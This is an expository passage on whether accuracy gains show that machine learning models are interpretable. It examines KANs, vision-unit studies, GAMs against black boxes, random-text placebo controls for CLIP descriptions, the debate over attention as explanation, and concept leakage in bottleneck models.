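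The claim also does not hold reliably for language models. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026) replaces the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately, with several kinds of KAN, and trains the four main designs ten times each on about 10 million words. Two KAN designs predicted held-out text slightly better than a basic MLP, but a stronger MLP design did better still. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, all four scored between 62.4% and 63.1%. Only one KAN design reliably beat the basic MLP on this test, and it scored slightly lower than the basic MLP on a supplementary set of sentences.

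In a larger experiment with models of about 286 million parameters, the better of two KAN versions also had a higher loss than an MLP after the same amount of training. Alves and Vicente ran each of these models only once, so the result is weaker evidence than the ten-run comparison.

### Testing the interpretability claim

Alves and Vicente examined the interpretability of KANs separately, using spline-based models with six layers. They reconstructed all 884,736 edge curves in the feed-forward layers. These curves are part of the model's computation, so plotting one involves no guess about what the model does with that input. Plotting how one input affects one output of an MLP is less informative, because the MLP mixes its inputs before applying its fixed curves. This advantage of KANs does not depend on their accuracy.

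Alves and Vicente tested whether the curves are simple by trying to fit each of the 50 most active edges in each layer with one of six simple functions, such as a straight line or a cubic polynomial. In their main test, with a grid size of 2, they found a close fit for 93% of the curves. In a later comparison of grid sizes, the share was 97% at grid size 2, 18.7% at 5 and 13.3% at 10.

Alves and Vicente describe the models' validation losses as comparable, at 0.288, 0.312 and 0.371. The loss at grid size 10 is noticeably higher, so sizes 2 and 5 make a cleaner comparison. Between those two, the loss changed only slightly, but the share of simple curves fell sharply. A reader who knew only the loss could have inferred almost nothing about whether simple functions could describe the edges.

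Training also accounts for only about a third of the 93% share at grid size 2. Each curve at that size combines only six basic shapes, which leaves little room for complexity, and simple functions closely fitted about 63% of the curves even before training. Most of the successful fits were cubic polynomials, which can approximate many smooth curves over a short range. Alves and Vicente therefore warn against treating a good fit as the discovery of a law.

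The KANs examined for readability were also not the most accurate in the study. The spline-based KAN with grid size 2 scored about 59% on a shorter version of the grammar test, while the MLPs and the better KAN designs scored about 63%. The simple curves and the higher scores came from different designs, so together they don't describe any single KAN that was trained.

A KAN can also predict well while its individual curves are hard to interpret. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2025) trained a standard KAN on the function sin(*x*)/*x*. It fitted the function accurately, but none of its active curves matched a short formula, so its "symbolic fidelity", the share of active curves that do match one, was 0%. Their own version, which can select simple functions during training and is penalized for complexity, scored 100%.

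They found a similar contrast on data about the strength of concrete. The standard KAN was more accurate, explaining 91.5% of the variation in strength on test data against 89.4% for their version, but it was worse at capturing something engineers know, which is that concrete normally gets stronger as it ages. For 63.5% of the recipes they checked, the standard KAN predicted a substantial loss of strength at some point, compared with 8.8% for their version. The two versions differed in several parts of their training, so the experiment does not show that the simple functions caused the improvement.

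The symbolic fidelity score depends heavily on what counts as a match. On the concrete data, the standard KAN scored 0% when each curve had to match a single function very closely, but 83% with up to three functions and a looser tolerance. A paper could make the same network look unreadable or mostly readable through its choice of settings, so the interpretability line should include the threshold. Bagrow and Bongard also point out that simple curves can combine into a cumbersome formula.

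Even a short formula may not be stable. The standard way to extract one fits each curve separately, and several functions may fit the same curve almost equally well. In *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) found that the standard method often produced different formulas from the same data after minor changes to settings such as the random starting point and the network's width. This matters to a scientist who wants to read the formula as a law of nature, since at most one of several conflicting formulas can be right.

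Sovrano and colleagues propose trying each candidate function inside the whole network, retraining briefly, and keeping the candidate with the lowest overall error. In the best case, this reduced the median test error across settings by 99.8%. This is a performance result, since it measures how well the extracted formulas predict. The claim that the formulas are more consistent rests on a separate, qualitative comparison of the formulas.

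Some KAN researchers also support the interpretability claim by showing that the curves are useful. Alves and Vicente ranked edges by how active their curves were and removed the least active 20–25% with almost no increase in loss. But when they removed the least active nodes from an MLP, it tolerated about the same amount of pruning. The ranking helped identify parts to remove, but successful pruning alone is not evidence that KANs are easier to understand than MLPs.

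None of these measurements involves a person reading the model. A scientist with a three-variable problem may be able to study every curve in a small KAN, but the language model has 884,736 curves. Looking at each one for ten seconds would take more than 100 days without a break, and the reader would still have to work out how they combine. The download page for the KAN software also notes that interpretability "can mean wildly different things for LLM and for science". To test the original claim directly, researchers could give one group of scientists a KAN and another group an equally accurate MLP with the best available post-hoc plots, then compare how well each group predicts its model's outputs on new inputs.

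## Whether more accurate models are easier to understand

More accurate models are not generally easier to understand, and readable models are not generally less accurate, though many people believe they must be. If accuracy and interpretability did rise together, a high score would be indirect evidence that people can understand a model. For the KANs in the language-model experiment, loss was a poor guide to whether simple functions could describe the curves, but that was only one kind of network.

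### Nine vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image classifiers whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. The oldest, GoogLeNet, came out almost a decade before the study and had 6.8 million parameters, while the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

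Researchers had two reasons to expect the larger models to be easier to interpret. First, earlier work had found that models trained on more data make decisions more like those of humans, perhaps because they rely on features that people also use. Second, larger models have more units (the individual channels or neurons inside a network), so they have room to represent each feature with its own unit. In a small network, one unit may have to represent several unrelated features, such as cat faces and car doors.

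The experiment tested whether people could work out what a single unit responds to. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. In one version the example images were photographs, and in the other an algorithm had generated them to produce extreme activations. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units, and the main analysis used the 76,000 responses that passed quality checks.

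With photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, and ImageNet accuracy made no visible difference. With generated images, their scores seemed to fall as the models became more accurate. No newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were harder. The study was designed to detect gaps of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones.

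The one partial exception was a version of the classifier ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool it. With generated images, participants did significantly better on this model than on any other except GoogLeNet. This suggests that the training method can affect interpretability, but it doesn't support using accuracy as a stand-in for interpretability, because this kind of training usually lowers accuracy. Even for this model, photographs helped participants more than generated images did.

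The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with new images that produced slightly less extreme responses from the unit. Scores dropped sharply, and with generated images they fell almost to chance. Participants had mostly learned to recognize a unit's most extreme responses.

The study's main limitation is that it tested only single units. A network can also represent a concept as a pattern across many units, and newer models might be easier to understand at that level. The comparison with GoogLeNet was also slightly uneven, because its units came only from the last layer of each block, while most other models contributed units from a wider range of layers. Even so, the result is strong evidence against assuming that a model with a better ImageNet score has units that people can interpret more easily.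 *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a 2026 comparison of vision models, supports the same conclusion.

### Accuracy and stable explanations

*Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (Liu and Udell, 2020) seems to point the other way. Liu and Udell trained several kinds of model on 25 datasets, lowered their accuracy by giving them less training data, and used explanation methods to rank the input features by importance. They repeated this on 200 random resamples of each dataset and found that the rankings from different samples agreed more closely as accuracy rose.

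Stability doesn't establish that a ranking is faithful, or that reading it helps anyone understand the model better. A method that always listed the features in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable. Stability is still useful, since an engineer has little reason to trust a ranking that changes with every sample. But higher accuracy may not have caused the stability, because reducing the training data can both lower accuracy and make the rankings more variable. When several kinds of model were highly accurate, logistic regression, the simplest of them, produced the most stable overall rankings.

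### The supposed trade-off

The belief that readable models must be less accurate often appears as a chart with accuracy on one axis and interpretability on the other. On the chart, neural networks are at the accurate but opaque end, and decision trees are at the readable but inaccurate end. Leblanc and Germain (2024), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, reproduce eight published versions of this chart. Like Lipton, they object to treating all models in a class as equally interpretable.

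In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) criticizes a well-known chart of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability from DARPA, the US defense research agency. Rudin writes that the chart "was not generated by any data" and notes that its axes have no units. Rudin also asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

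Rudin's best-known counterexample is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offenses had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This result is a good reason for courts not to pay for a secret formula, but it is weaker evidence about complex machine learning. As Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that the formula would be readable if the company published it.

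In Rudin's work on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly, which a comparison on a fixed dataset would not show.

Rudin's argument is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as tables of ages and test results. The usual readable alternative on such data is the generalized additive model (GAM). It learns one curve for each variable and adds up the results, as a single node in a KAN does. One popular GAM, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds its curves from many small decision trees.

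In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven generalized additive models (GAMs) with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. The researchers themselves judged interpretability from the models' plots, so their evidence on accuracy is stronger than their evidence on interpretability.

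Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more variables. But most of the networks were small by current standards, and 70% of those with a reported depth had a single hidden layer, so the review provides little evidence about the best networks available now.

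Averages can also hide large differences between datasets. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Data | EBM | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten datasets | 86.6% | 85.5% | 86.6% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS data) | 74.3% | 67.4% | 74.5% |
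| Deaths in intensive care (MIMIC-II) | 83.4% | 86.0% | 84.7% |

The EBM matched the boosted trees on average and easily beat the random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on the rearrest data. On the intensive-care data, the random forest did better than every GAM in the study, so a hospital that chose an EBM for that task would give up some accuracy.

Larger benchmarks are less favorable to readable models. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system. A tuned EBM scored 1236, and a tuned version of LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method, scored 1450. That gap means LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 77% of datasets. Elo ignores the size of each win, so the benchmark also compares each method's error with the lowest error on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 15% lower than the EBM's and 9% lower than LightGBM's.

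The most accurate methods have since moved further ahead. Tabular foundation models are large networks that train on many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the benchmark's ten best methods are all either such models or automated systems that tune and combine other models. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks the leading foundation model about 550 Elo points above LightGBM. These networks are hard to interpret, and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that understanding of how they compute their predictions is still very limited.

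Even these models aren't always the most accurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares models that screen people for heart disease. In one comparison, an EBM scored 0.8430 and a tabular foundation model scored 0.8440. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the foundation model took about 19 minutes.

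Choosing a readable model may also mean longer training rather than lower accuracy. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train.

Rudin's claim that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not *necessary* therefore still holds, but the evidence no longer supports a general assumption that readable models match the best black boxes on tabular data. Anyone with a new problem should train both and measure the gap.

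### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Readable models that are equally accurate may still give conflicting explanations. Chang and colleagues trained different kinds of GAM on the COMPAS data, and the best of them had AUCs between 74.2% and 74.5%, differences much smaller than the variation between training runs. Yet a GAM built from smooth curves showed a strong effect of race on the risk of rearrest, while a sparse version of the EBM showed almost none. The sparse version had a slightly higher AUC, so a researcher who chose by accuracy might wrongly conclude that the data contained no racial disparity.

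A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that every patient on ward 7 has kidney disease and no other patient does. Let *w* be 1 for patients on ward 7 and 0 for everyone else, and let *k* be 1 for patients with kidney disease and 0 for everyone else. These three formulas give every patient the same risk score:

risk = 2*w*

risk = 2*k*

risk = *w* + *k*

No accuracy test on this hospital's patients could distinguish between the two models, although the first ignores kidney disease. Real variables rarely match so exactly, but race is correlated with other variables in the COMPAS data. The sparse EBM favors the strongest variables, so those variables can absorb most of the effect of race.

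Each GAM's curves describe that GAM faithfully, but they may still misrepresent the world. Chang and colleagues give an example from intensive care. Doctors often don't measure blood oxygenation in healthier patients, and the dataset had the average, 332, in place of the missing measurements. The EBM's curve showed a sudden drop in risk at 332, which could alert a researcher to the substitution. The smooth GAM's curve blurred the drop and distorted the risk for nearby values, although its AUC was only 0.6 points lower than the EBM's.

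They also created 30 datasets from known curves to check whether each GAM recovered them. They ranked the methods by accuracy and by how closely their curves matched the true ones. On average, the smooth GAM ranked 1.22 places lower for matching the true curves than for accuracy, while the EBM ranked 0.47 places lower. Accuracy was therefore a less reliable guide to the true curves for some methods than for others.

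The three ward formulas would stop agreeing if the hospital moved its kidney patients to another ward. Simplified stand-ins for complicated models have the same problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks similar to language models on controlled tasks, including matching nested brackets and completing code. They then simplified the networks' internal representations and compared the results with the originals.

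The simplified versions matched the original networks closely on data like the training data, but less closely on new kinds of structure. In some cases the original network handled the new structures correctly and the simplified version did not, so a researcher who studied only the simplified version would have missed part of what the network could do. High agreement on familiar data is not enough to support claims about a model's behavior on other kinds of data. Researchers should also measure agreement on the new kinds of data for which they want to explain the model's behavior.

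### Measuring performance and interpretability separately

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measure interpretability separately from performance. The OpenAI researchers trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on Python code. During training they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

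They measured performance by the model's loss when predicting code. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task well when they froze everything else at its average activation. Their interpretability score was the average number of connections in these circuits, with fewer being better.

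The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code about equally well, so better performance can't explain the difference in size.

Whether performance and interpretability improved together depended on what the researchers changed. When they removed more weights from a model of fixed size, its circuits became smaller but its loss got worse. When they made the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights, both measures improved. A paper that reported only one of these experiments could suggest either that performance and interpretability conflict or that they improve together. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

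Circuit size is an imperfect measure of interpretability, and Gao and colleagues themselves call it "only a proxy". A researcher can probably trace nine connections more easily than 150. Removing the circuits also severely damaged performance on the tasks, which suggests that they do what the researchers say they do. But circuit size measures how much there is to trace, not whether each part makes sense. On harder tasks, many neurons were still involved in several concepts at once. The count also treats individual neurons and channels as the basic parts, so a dense model that does something simple with a combination of neurons may look more complicated than it is.

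To check whether small circuits were understandable, the researchers spent about a day studying each of three by hand. They found that one model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that was right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake. The correct prediction is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size, because a wrong account would probably not have predicted the error.

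However, they chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity, and the experts who interpreted them had built the method. The bracket circuit's six channels also had 283 connections to the rest of the network, so someone who didn't already know which task to look for would have much more to trace.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later used a different measure, testing whether single weights have understandable roles. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models do, unlike in dense models. This makes it less likely that sparse models seem more interpretable only because interpretability was measured by counting connections.

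## Testing what produces the accuracy gain

A placebo control tests whether an accuracy gain depends on what the readable part of a method means. It has four steps:

1. List what the readable part adds besides meaning, such as the number of pieces, their length and the parameters they need.
2. Build a replacement that matches it on all of these but means nothing.
3. Rerun the whole method with the replacement, including any training and tuning, with several random seeds.
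4. Compare the result with both the full method and the plain baseline.

Suppose the standard hospital network is right for 80% of patients, the network with twenty named factors is right for 83%, and a placebo network that learned its factors from shuffled labels is right for 82.5%. The extra structure then accounts for about 2.5 points of the 3-point gain, and the meaning of the factors accounts for about half a point.

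Step 3 retrains the network because scrambling the factors inside a finished network would show only that this network uses them. Its later layers learned to work with the original factors, so scrambling them would ruin its predictions. A network trained on meaningless factors from the start might still be as accurate as the original.

### Random words in place of descriptions

CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions. It turns an image or a piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers), and an image's vector is usually close to the vector of a caption that fits it. To classify a photo, researchers compare its vector with those of short texts, one for each class, such as "A photo of a hen", and pick the class whose text is closest.

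Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 to list visual features of each class. They then compared each photo with several texts per class, such as "lion, which has tawny or golden fur", and averaged the results:

score of class *c* for photo *x* = (1/*n*) × [*φ*(*d*₁, *x*) + … + *φ*(*d*ₙ, *x*)]

Here *φ* measures how well a description *d* matches the photo. Menon and Vondrick call the method "inherently explainable" because anyone can read which descriptions scored highly. They also write, "Rather than compromising performance metrics, our approach improves accuracy". So they don't use accuracy as proof of explainability, but they do treat gains of up to 7 points on satellite images as a sign that GPT-3 provides useful knowledge even in niche domains. That inference needs a placebo control, especially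 since every text still contains the class name. A high score for "tiger, which has stripes" could come mostly from the word "tiger".

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, ran that control. They replaced the descriptions with random words such as "foot loud" and random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m", using the same random texts for every class. These are their results for one version of CLIP:

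| Dataset | Plain CLIP | Real descriptions | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight datasets | 57.34% | 58.56% | 58.57% |
| ImageNet | 62.01% | 63.12% | 63.31% |
| Satellite images | 40.78% | 43.29% | 44.31% |
| Pets | 85.06% | 86.54% | 85.70% |
| Textures | 43.18% | 43.99% | 43.16% |

On average, GPT-3's descriptions added 1.22 points and random text added 1.23. Random text did better on the satellite images, so the gain there is poor evidence that GPT-3 contributed knowledge about them. GPT-3's descriptions were about 0.8 points ahead on pets and textures, where their meaning may have helped. With two other versions of CLIP, they were ahead by an average of 0.2 and 0.6 points.

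Roth and colleagues used 30 random texts per class, which does not match the number of real descriptions. In a stricter comparison, they gave every class the same set of real descriptions, drawn at random from the whole dataset's pool and equal in size to the average number per class. This version scored 58.16%, still achieving about two thirds of the gain.

The original gain was also larger because the baseline was weak. Menon and Vondrick compared their method with bare class names and reported a rise on ImageNet from 58.46% to 62.97%. Roth and colleagues' baseline put "A photo of a" before each name and scored 62.01%, and the descriptions improved on it by only 1.11 points.

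### Why averaging over texts helps

Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. A simplified model shows how this could work. Treat the vector for each text as the ideal vector for its class plus an error caused by the wording:

vector for text *d* = *u* + *e*(*d*)

A single text keeps its whole error, but the average of 30 texts is *u* plus the average of their errors, which mostly cancel out if they point in unrelated directions. The class name appears in every text, so its contribution remains. Random characters can therefore help by varying the wording around the name.

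Two further experiments by Roth and colleagues fit this account. In the first, they added random noise directly to the vector of the plain text and averaged the noisy copies, which brought no notable benefit. The model predicts this, because the copies average back to the original vector with its error unchanged. In the second, they replaced the average with the single best-matching description, and accuracy across eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP's 55.01%.

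But CLIP does respond to the content of descriptions. When Roth and colleagues gave each class the full list of descriptions from another class, average accuracy fell to 55.03%. A researcher who used only this control would conclude that the real descriptions added 3.5 points. But swapped descriptions are a poor placebo because they can be misleading rather than meaningless, such as when a lion is described as yellow with a stop sign. They can show whether the classifier is sensitive to the content, but not whether the correct content is better than none.

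### When the meaning did help

Some meaningful text did improve the classifier. Roth and colleagues asked GPT-3 for one broad concept per dataset and put it before the class name, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle". This can resolve ambiguous names such as "boxer", which could be a dog or an athlete. Concepts alone raised plain CLIP's average accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96%, although they applied to only five of the eight datasets. Adding random text to the concepts raised the average to 59.47%, and adding GPT-3's descriptions to both raised it to 60.21%.

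The last step suggests that real descriptions can contribute something beyond random text. They also changed more individual predictions than random text did, even on datasets where the two had similar accuracy. But the benefit was inconsistent. On three further datasets (flowers, aircraft and cars), adding real descriptions to the concepts and random text barely changed the average accuracy, at 51.67% against 51.78%.

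Roth and colleagues tested the concepts by swapping them between datasets. On pets, the correct concept, "breed", gave 86.73% accuracy, while the four wrong ones gave between 79.91% and 83.65%, all below plain CLIP. On satellite images, "land use" raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%, but "food" raised it almost as much, to 47.81%. The concept's meaning clearly mattered for pets, but it explains little of the much larger gain on satellite images.

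Menon and Vondrick also report a result that is hard to attribute to averaging. They added five photos of Wordle, a word game that became popular after CLIP was trained, to 50,000 other images. Plain CLIP found none of the five in its top ten matches, while the version with descriptions found all five. They did not test random text, but random text seems unlikely to help with a name that CLIP had never learned.

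Even when a description affects the score, readers may misunderstand how. Menon and Vondrick found that "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" matched *stock photos* of jaguars particularly well. A reader who saw a high score for that description would probably think the model had recognized the animal's build.

Random text has since become a baseline for other methods. *Concept Flow Models* (2026), for example, uses random phrases to test a classifier that makes its predictions through named concepts.

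### Attention and translation

Attention is an older case of a component that seemed to improve both accuracy and interpretability. Early translation networks compressed each source sentence into one vector of fixed length, which worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead gave the network a fresh weighted average of the source words' vectors for each word of the translation:

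context = *α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*h*ₙ

Each *h* is the vector for one source word in its context. The attention weights *α* add up to 1, and the network recomputes them for each output word. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 17.82 to 26.75.

The weights could also be plotted as readable pictures. As the network wrote "zone économique européenne", the largest weights moved backwards through "European Economic Area", matching the French word order. Bahdanau and colleagues showed four such pictures, three of them for randomly selected sentences, and reported that the alignments agreed with their intuition. The pictures are evidence that the alignments are plausible, but performance was measured separately, by BLEU scores on 3,003 test sentences.

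The new network also read the source sentence in both directions, so attention may not account for the entire gain. But it probably accounts for much of it, since the network stayed accurate on long sentences, where a single fixed-length vector should cause the most trouble.

### Whether attention explains predictions

Researchers later presented attention weights as explanations in many other tasks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights explain models' predictions in text classification, question answering and logical inference between sentences. They mainly used networks that process text in both directions, so each word's vector also carries information about its neighbours.

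They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word, and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. On movie reviews, the rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was about 0.37 with sensitivity and 0.30 with deletion. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with sensitivity was about 0.65. A large weight on "waste" is easier to interpret in that network because the weighted vector represents only that word.

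Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. For one negative review, randomly rearranging the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave almost the same prediction. In the same review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", but the output was 0.01 in both cases. Recognizing diabetes from hospital notes was a partial exception, perhaps because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

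They concluded that attention consistently improves performance but is questionable as an explanation. They also acknowledged that neither of the other importance measures is a ground truth and that they had not tested translation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text in a trained network, which does not show that any trained model would produce those weights. They therefore trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. They succeeded, so part of the original criticism holds, although the weights generally differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found.

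In their reply, they also trained control networks that gave every word the same weight, which keeps the averaging but removes any emphasis on particular words. The table shows F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
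| Movie reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Movie review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learned attention helped most on the diabetes task and made almost no difference on the last two tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those two from their further tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The lack of improvement is a good reason not to credit attention for the accuracy on those tasks, but it doesn't quite prove that the trained network ignores its attention weights, since a network may rely on a component that another network can do without.

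In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes task, that network scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.503 with weights from the imitating model, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights from the original network. The original weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. But this is another performance result, and it does not establish that the original network used those words in the way a reader would assume.

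The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that very different attention weights can accompany the same predictions, and they advise caution about treating attention as the only faithful explanation. They argue that attention can still be a plausible explanation, though its plausibility needs testing with people. Most of these experiments predate the widespread study of attention in transformers, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes later work in which whether attention counts as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

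### How named concepts leak information

The hospital network in the invented abstract is a concept bottleneck model. Its first stage predicts named concepts, such as "lives alone", and its second stage predicts the label using only the concept scores. Even with this design, the accuracy may not come from the concepts, because the scores are often soft (numbers such as 0.8 rather than yes or no) and can carry other information.

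Suppose half of all patients return to hospital, and living alone is equally common among those who return and those who don't. The first stage gives these scores for "lives alone":

| Patient | Will return | Will not return |
|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Lives with others | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If we round the scores to yes or no, every answer about living alone is correct. But the second stage can also predict every return correctly, because 0.1 and 0.8 always mean the patient will come back. Researchers call this leakage. A doctor who read "lives alone: 0.8" would wrongly think the patient's living situation had led to the prediction.

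*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The model had to classify digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Every 4 and 5 was removed from the data, so neither concept applied to any remaining digit. The concepts could not help, so accuracy should have been 50%, but with soft scores it was 69%.

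Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept stage first, without the odd-or-even labels, so joint training was not the cause. The scores still varied with the shapes of the digits. For example, the score for "is a 4" closely followed the main direction of variation among the images, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In a second experiment, the label was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The signs of two numbers determine the label half the time, when they match, and otherwise leave both labels equally likely, which limits the AUC to 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number. In a case like this, a higher AUC is a sign that the concept names no longer describe what the concept scores contain.

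### Measuring and reducing leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their concepts-task leakage score builds on this difference for each concept:

leakage = *I*(predicted concept; label) − *I*(true concept; label)

In the example above, the true answer about living alone carries 0 bits of information about whether the patient will return, and the soft score carries 1 bit, which determines it completely. The leakage is the difference, 1 bit. A second score measures how much extra information the predicted concepts carry about one another. Parisini and colleagues found that the two scores were good at predicting how models behave when a person corrects a wrong concept. In medicine, a doctor who corrects a leaking concept may change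 the prediction for reasons unrelated to the correction.

A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the concepts-task score to four designs, and three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored only 0.0017 because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Researchers should therefore also check that the predicted label depends on the concepts. Checking concept accuracy can't replace this test, since the concept predictions in the hospital example were perfect.

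The simplest remedy is to pass only yes-or-no answers to the second stage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that this brought accuracy back to about 50% on two datasets with uninformative concepts. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image. Such answers may leak nothing under Parisini and colleagues' definition, because the true answers contain the same information, but they can still produce an accurate model whose concepts mean nothing to a reader.

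A placebo control can reveal this problem without the true concept labels that the leakage score needs. Many recent models lack these labels because a language model wrote their concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced such concepts with random strings and with terms from Roman law. Accuracy on 100 classes of everyday images stayed above 85%.

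The cause was simple algebra. Both stages multiplied their input by a matrix, and two multiplications in a row are equivalent to one:

*W*₂(*W*₁*x*) = (*W*₂*W*₁)*x*

With enough concepts, the second stage can undo the first, so the whole model works like an ordinary classifier whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step to the first stage to prevent this. Replacing relevant concepts with random words then lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Accuracy was still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the meaningless concepts still carried information about the classes.

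De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found another cause of the accuracy gain in a system for recognizing bird species. With random words as concepts, the system was nearly as accurate as an ordinary black box while using only one or two concepts per prediction. It had assigned each concept to particular species and labelled the concept as present only in images of those species, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the species.

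When De Santis and colleagues labelled each concept across all species, accuracy dropped sharply for both random words and real concepts. They also recommend comparing models that use the same number of concepts per prediction, counting only the concepts that make up 95% of the total contribution. At five concepts, their method reached 73.70% accuracy on the birds, compared with 76.67% for the black box. Real concepts did better than random words at five concepts, but at ten or more, random words did about as well as real concepts. Limiting the number of concepts therefore reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

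*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter placebo, like the one in the hospital example. It shuffles the concept labels between training images and retrains the model. The labels keep their frequencies and their correlations with one another but are no longer related to the image or its class. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The new model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier design with language-model concepts leaked strongly.

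Preventing leakage by restricting the second stage to the concepts can reduce accuracy, especially if the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that the loss can be substantial. A hospital could reasonably accept some leakage to miss fewer patients, but it should then not tell doctors that the twenty factors account for each prediction.

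### Accuracy gains and human understanding

Even if the real hospital factors clearly beat the shuffled ones, the researchers would still need separate evidence that doctors can understand the real factors. The same limit applies to placebo controls for sparse autoencoder features and for the reasoning text that language models write before answering.

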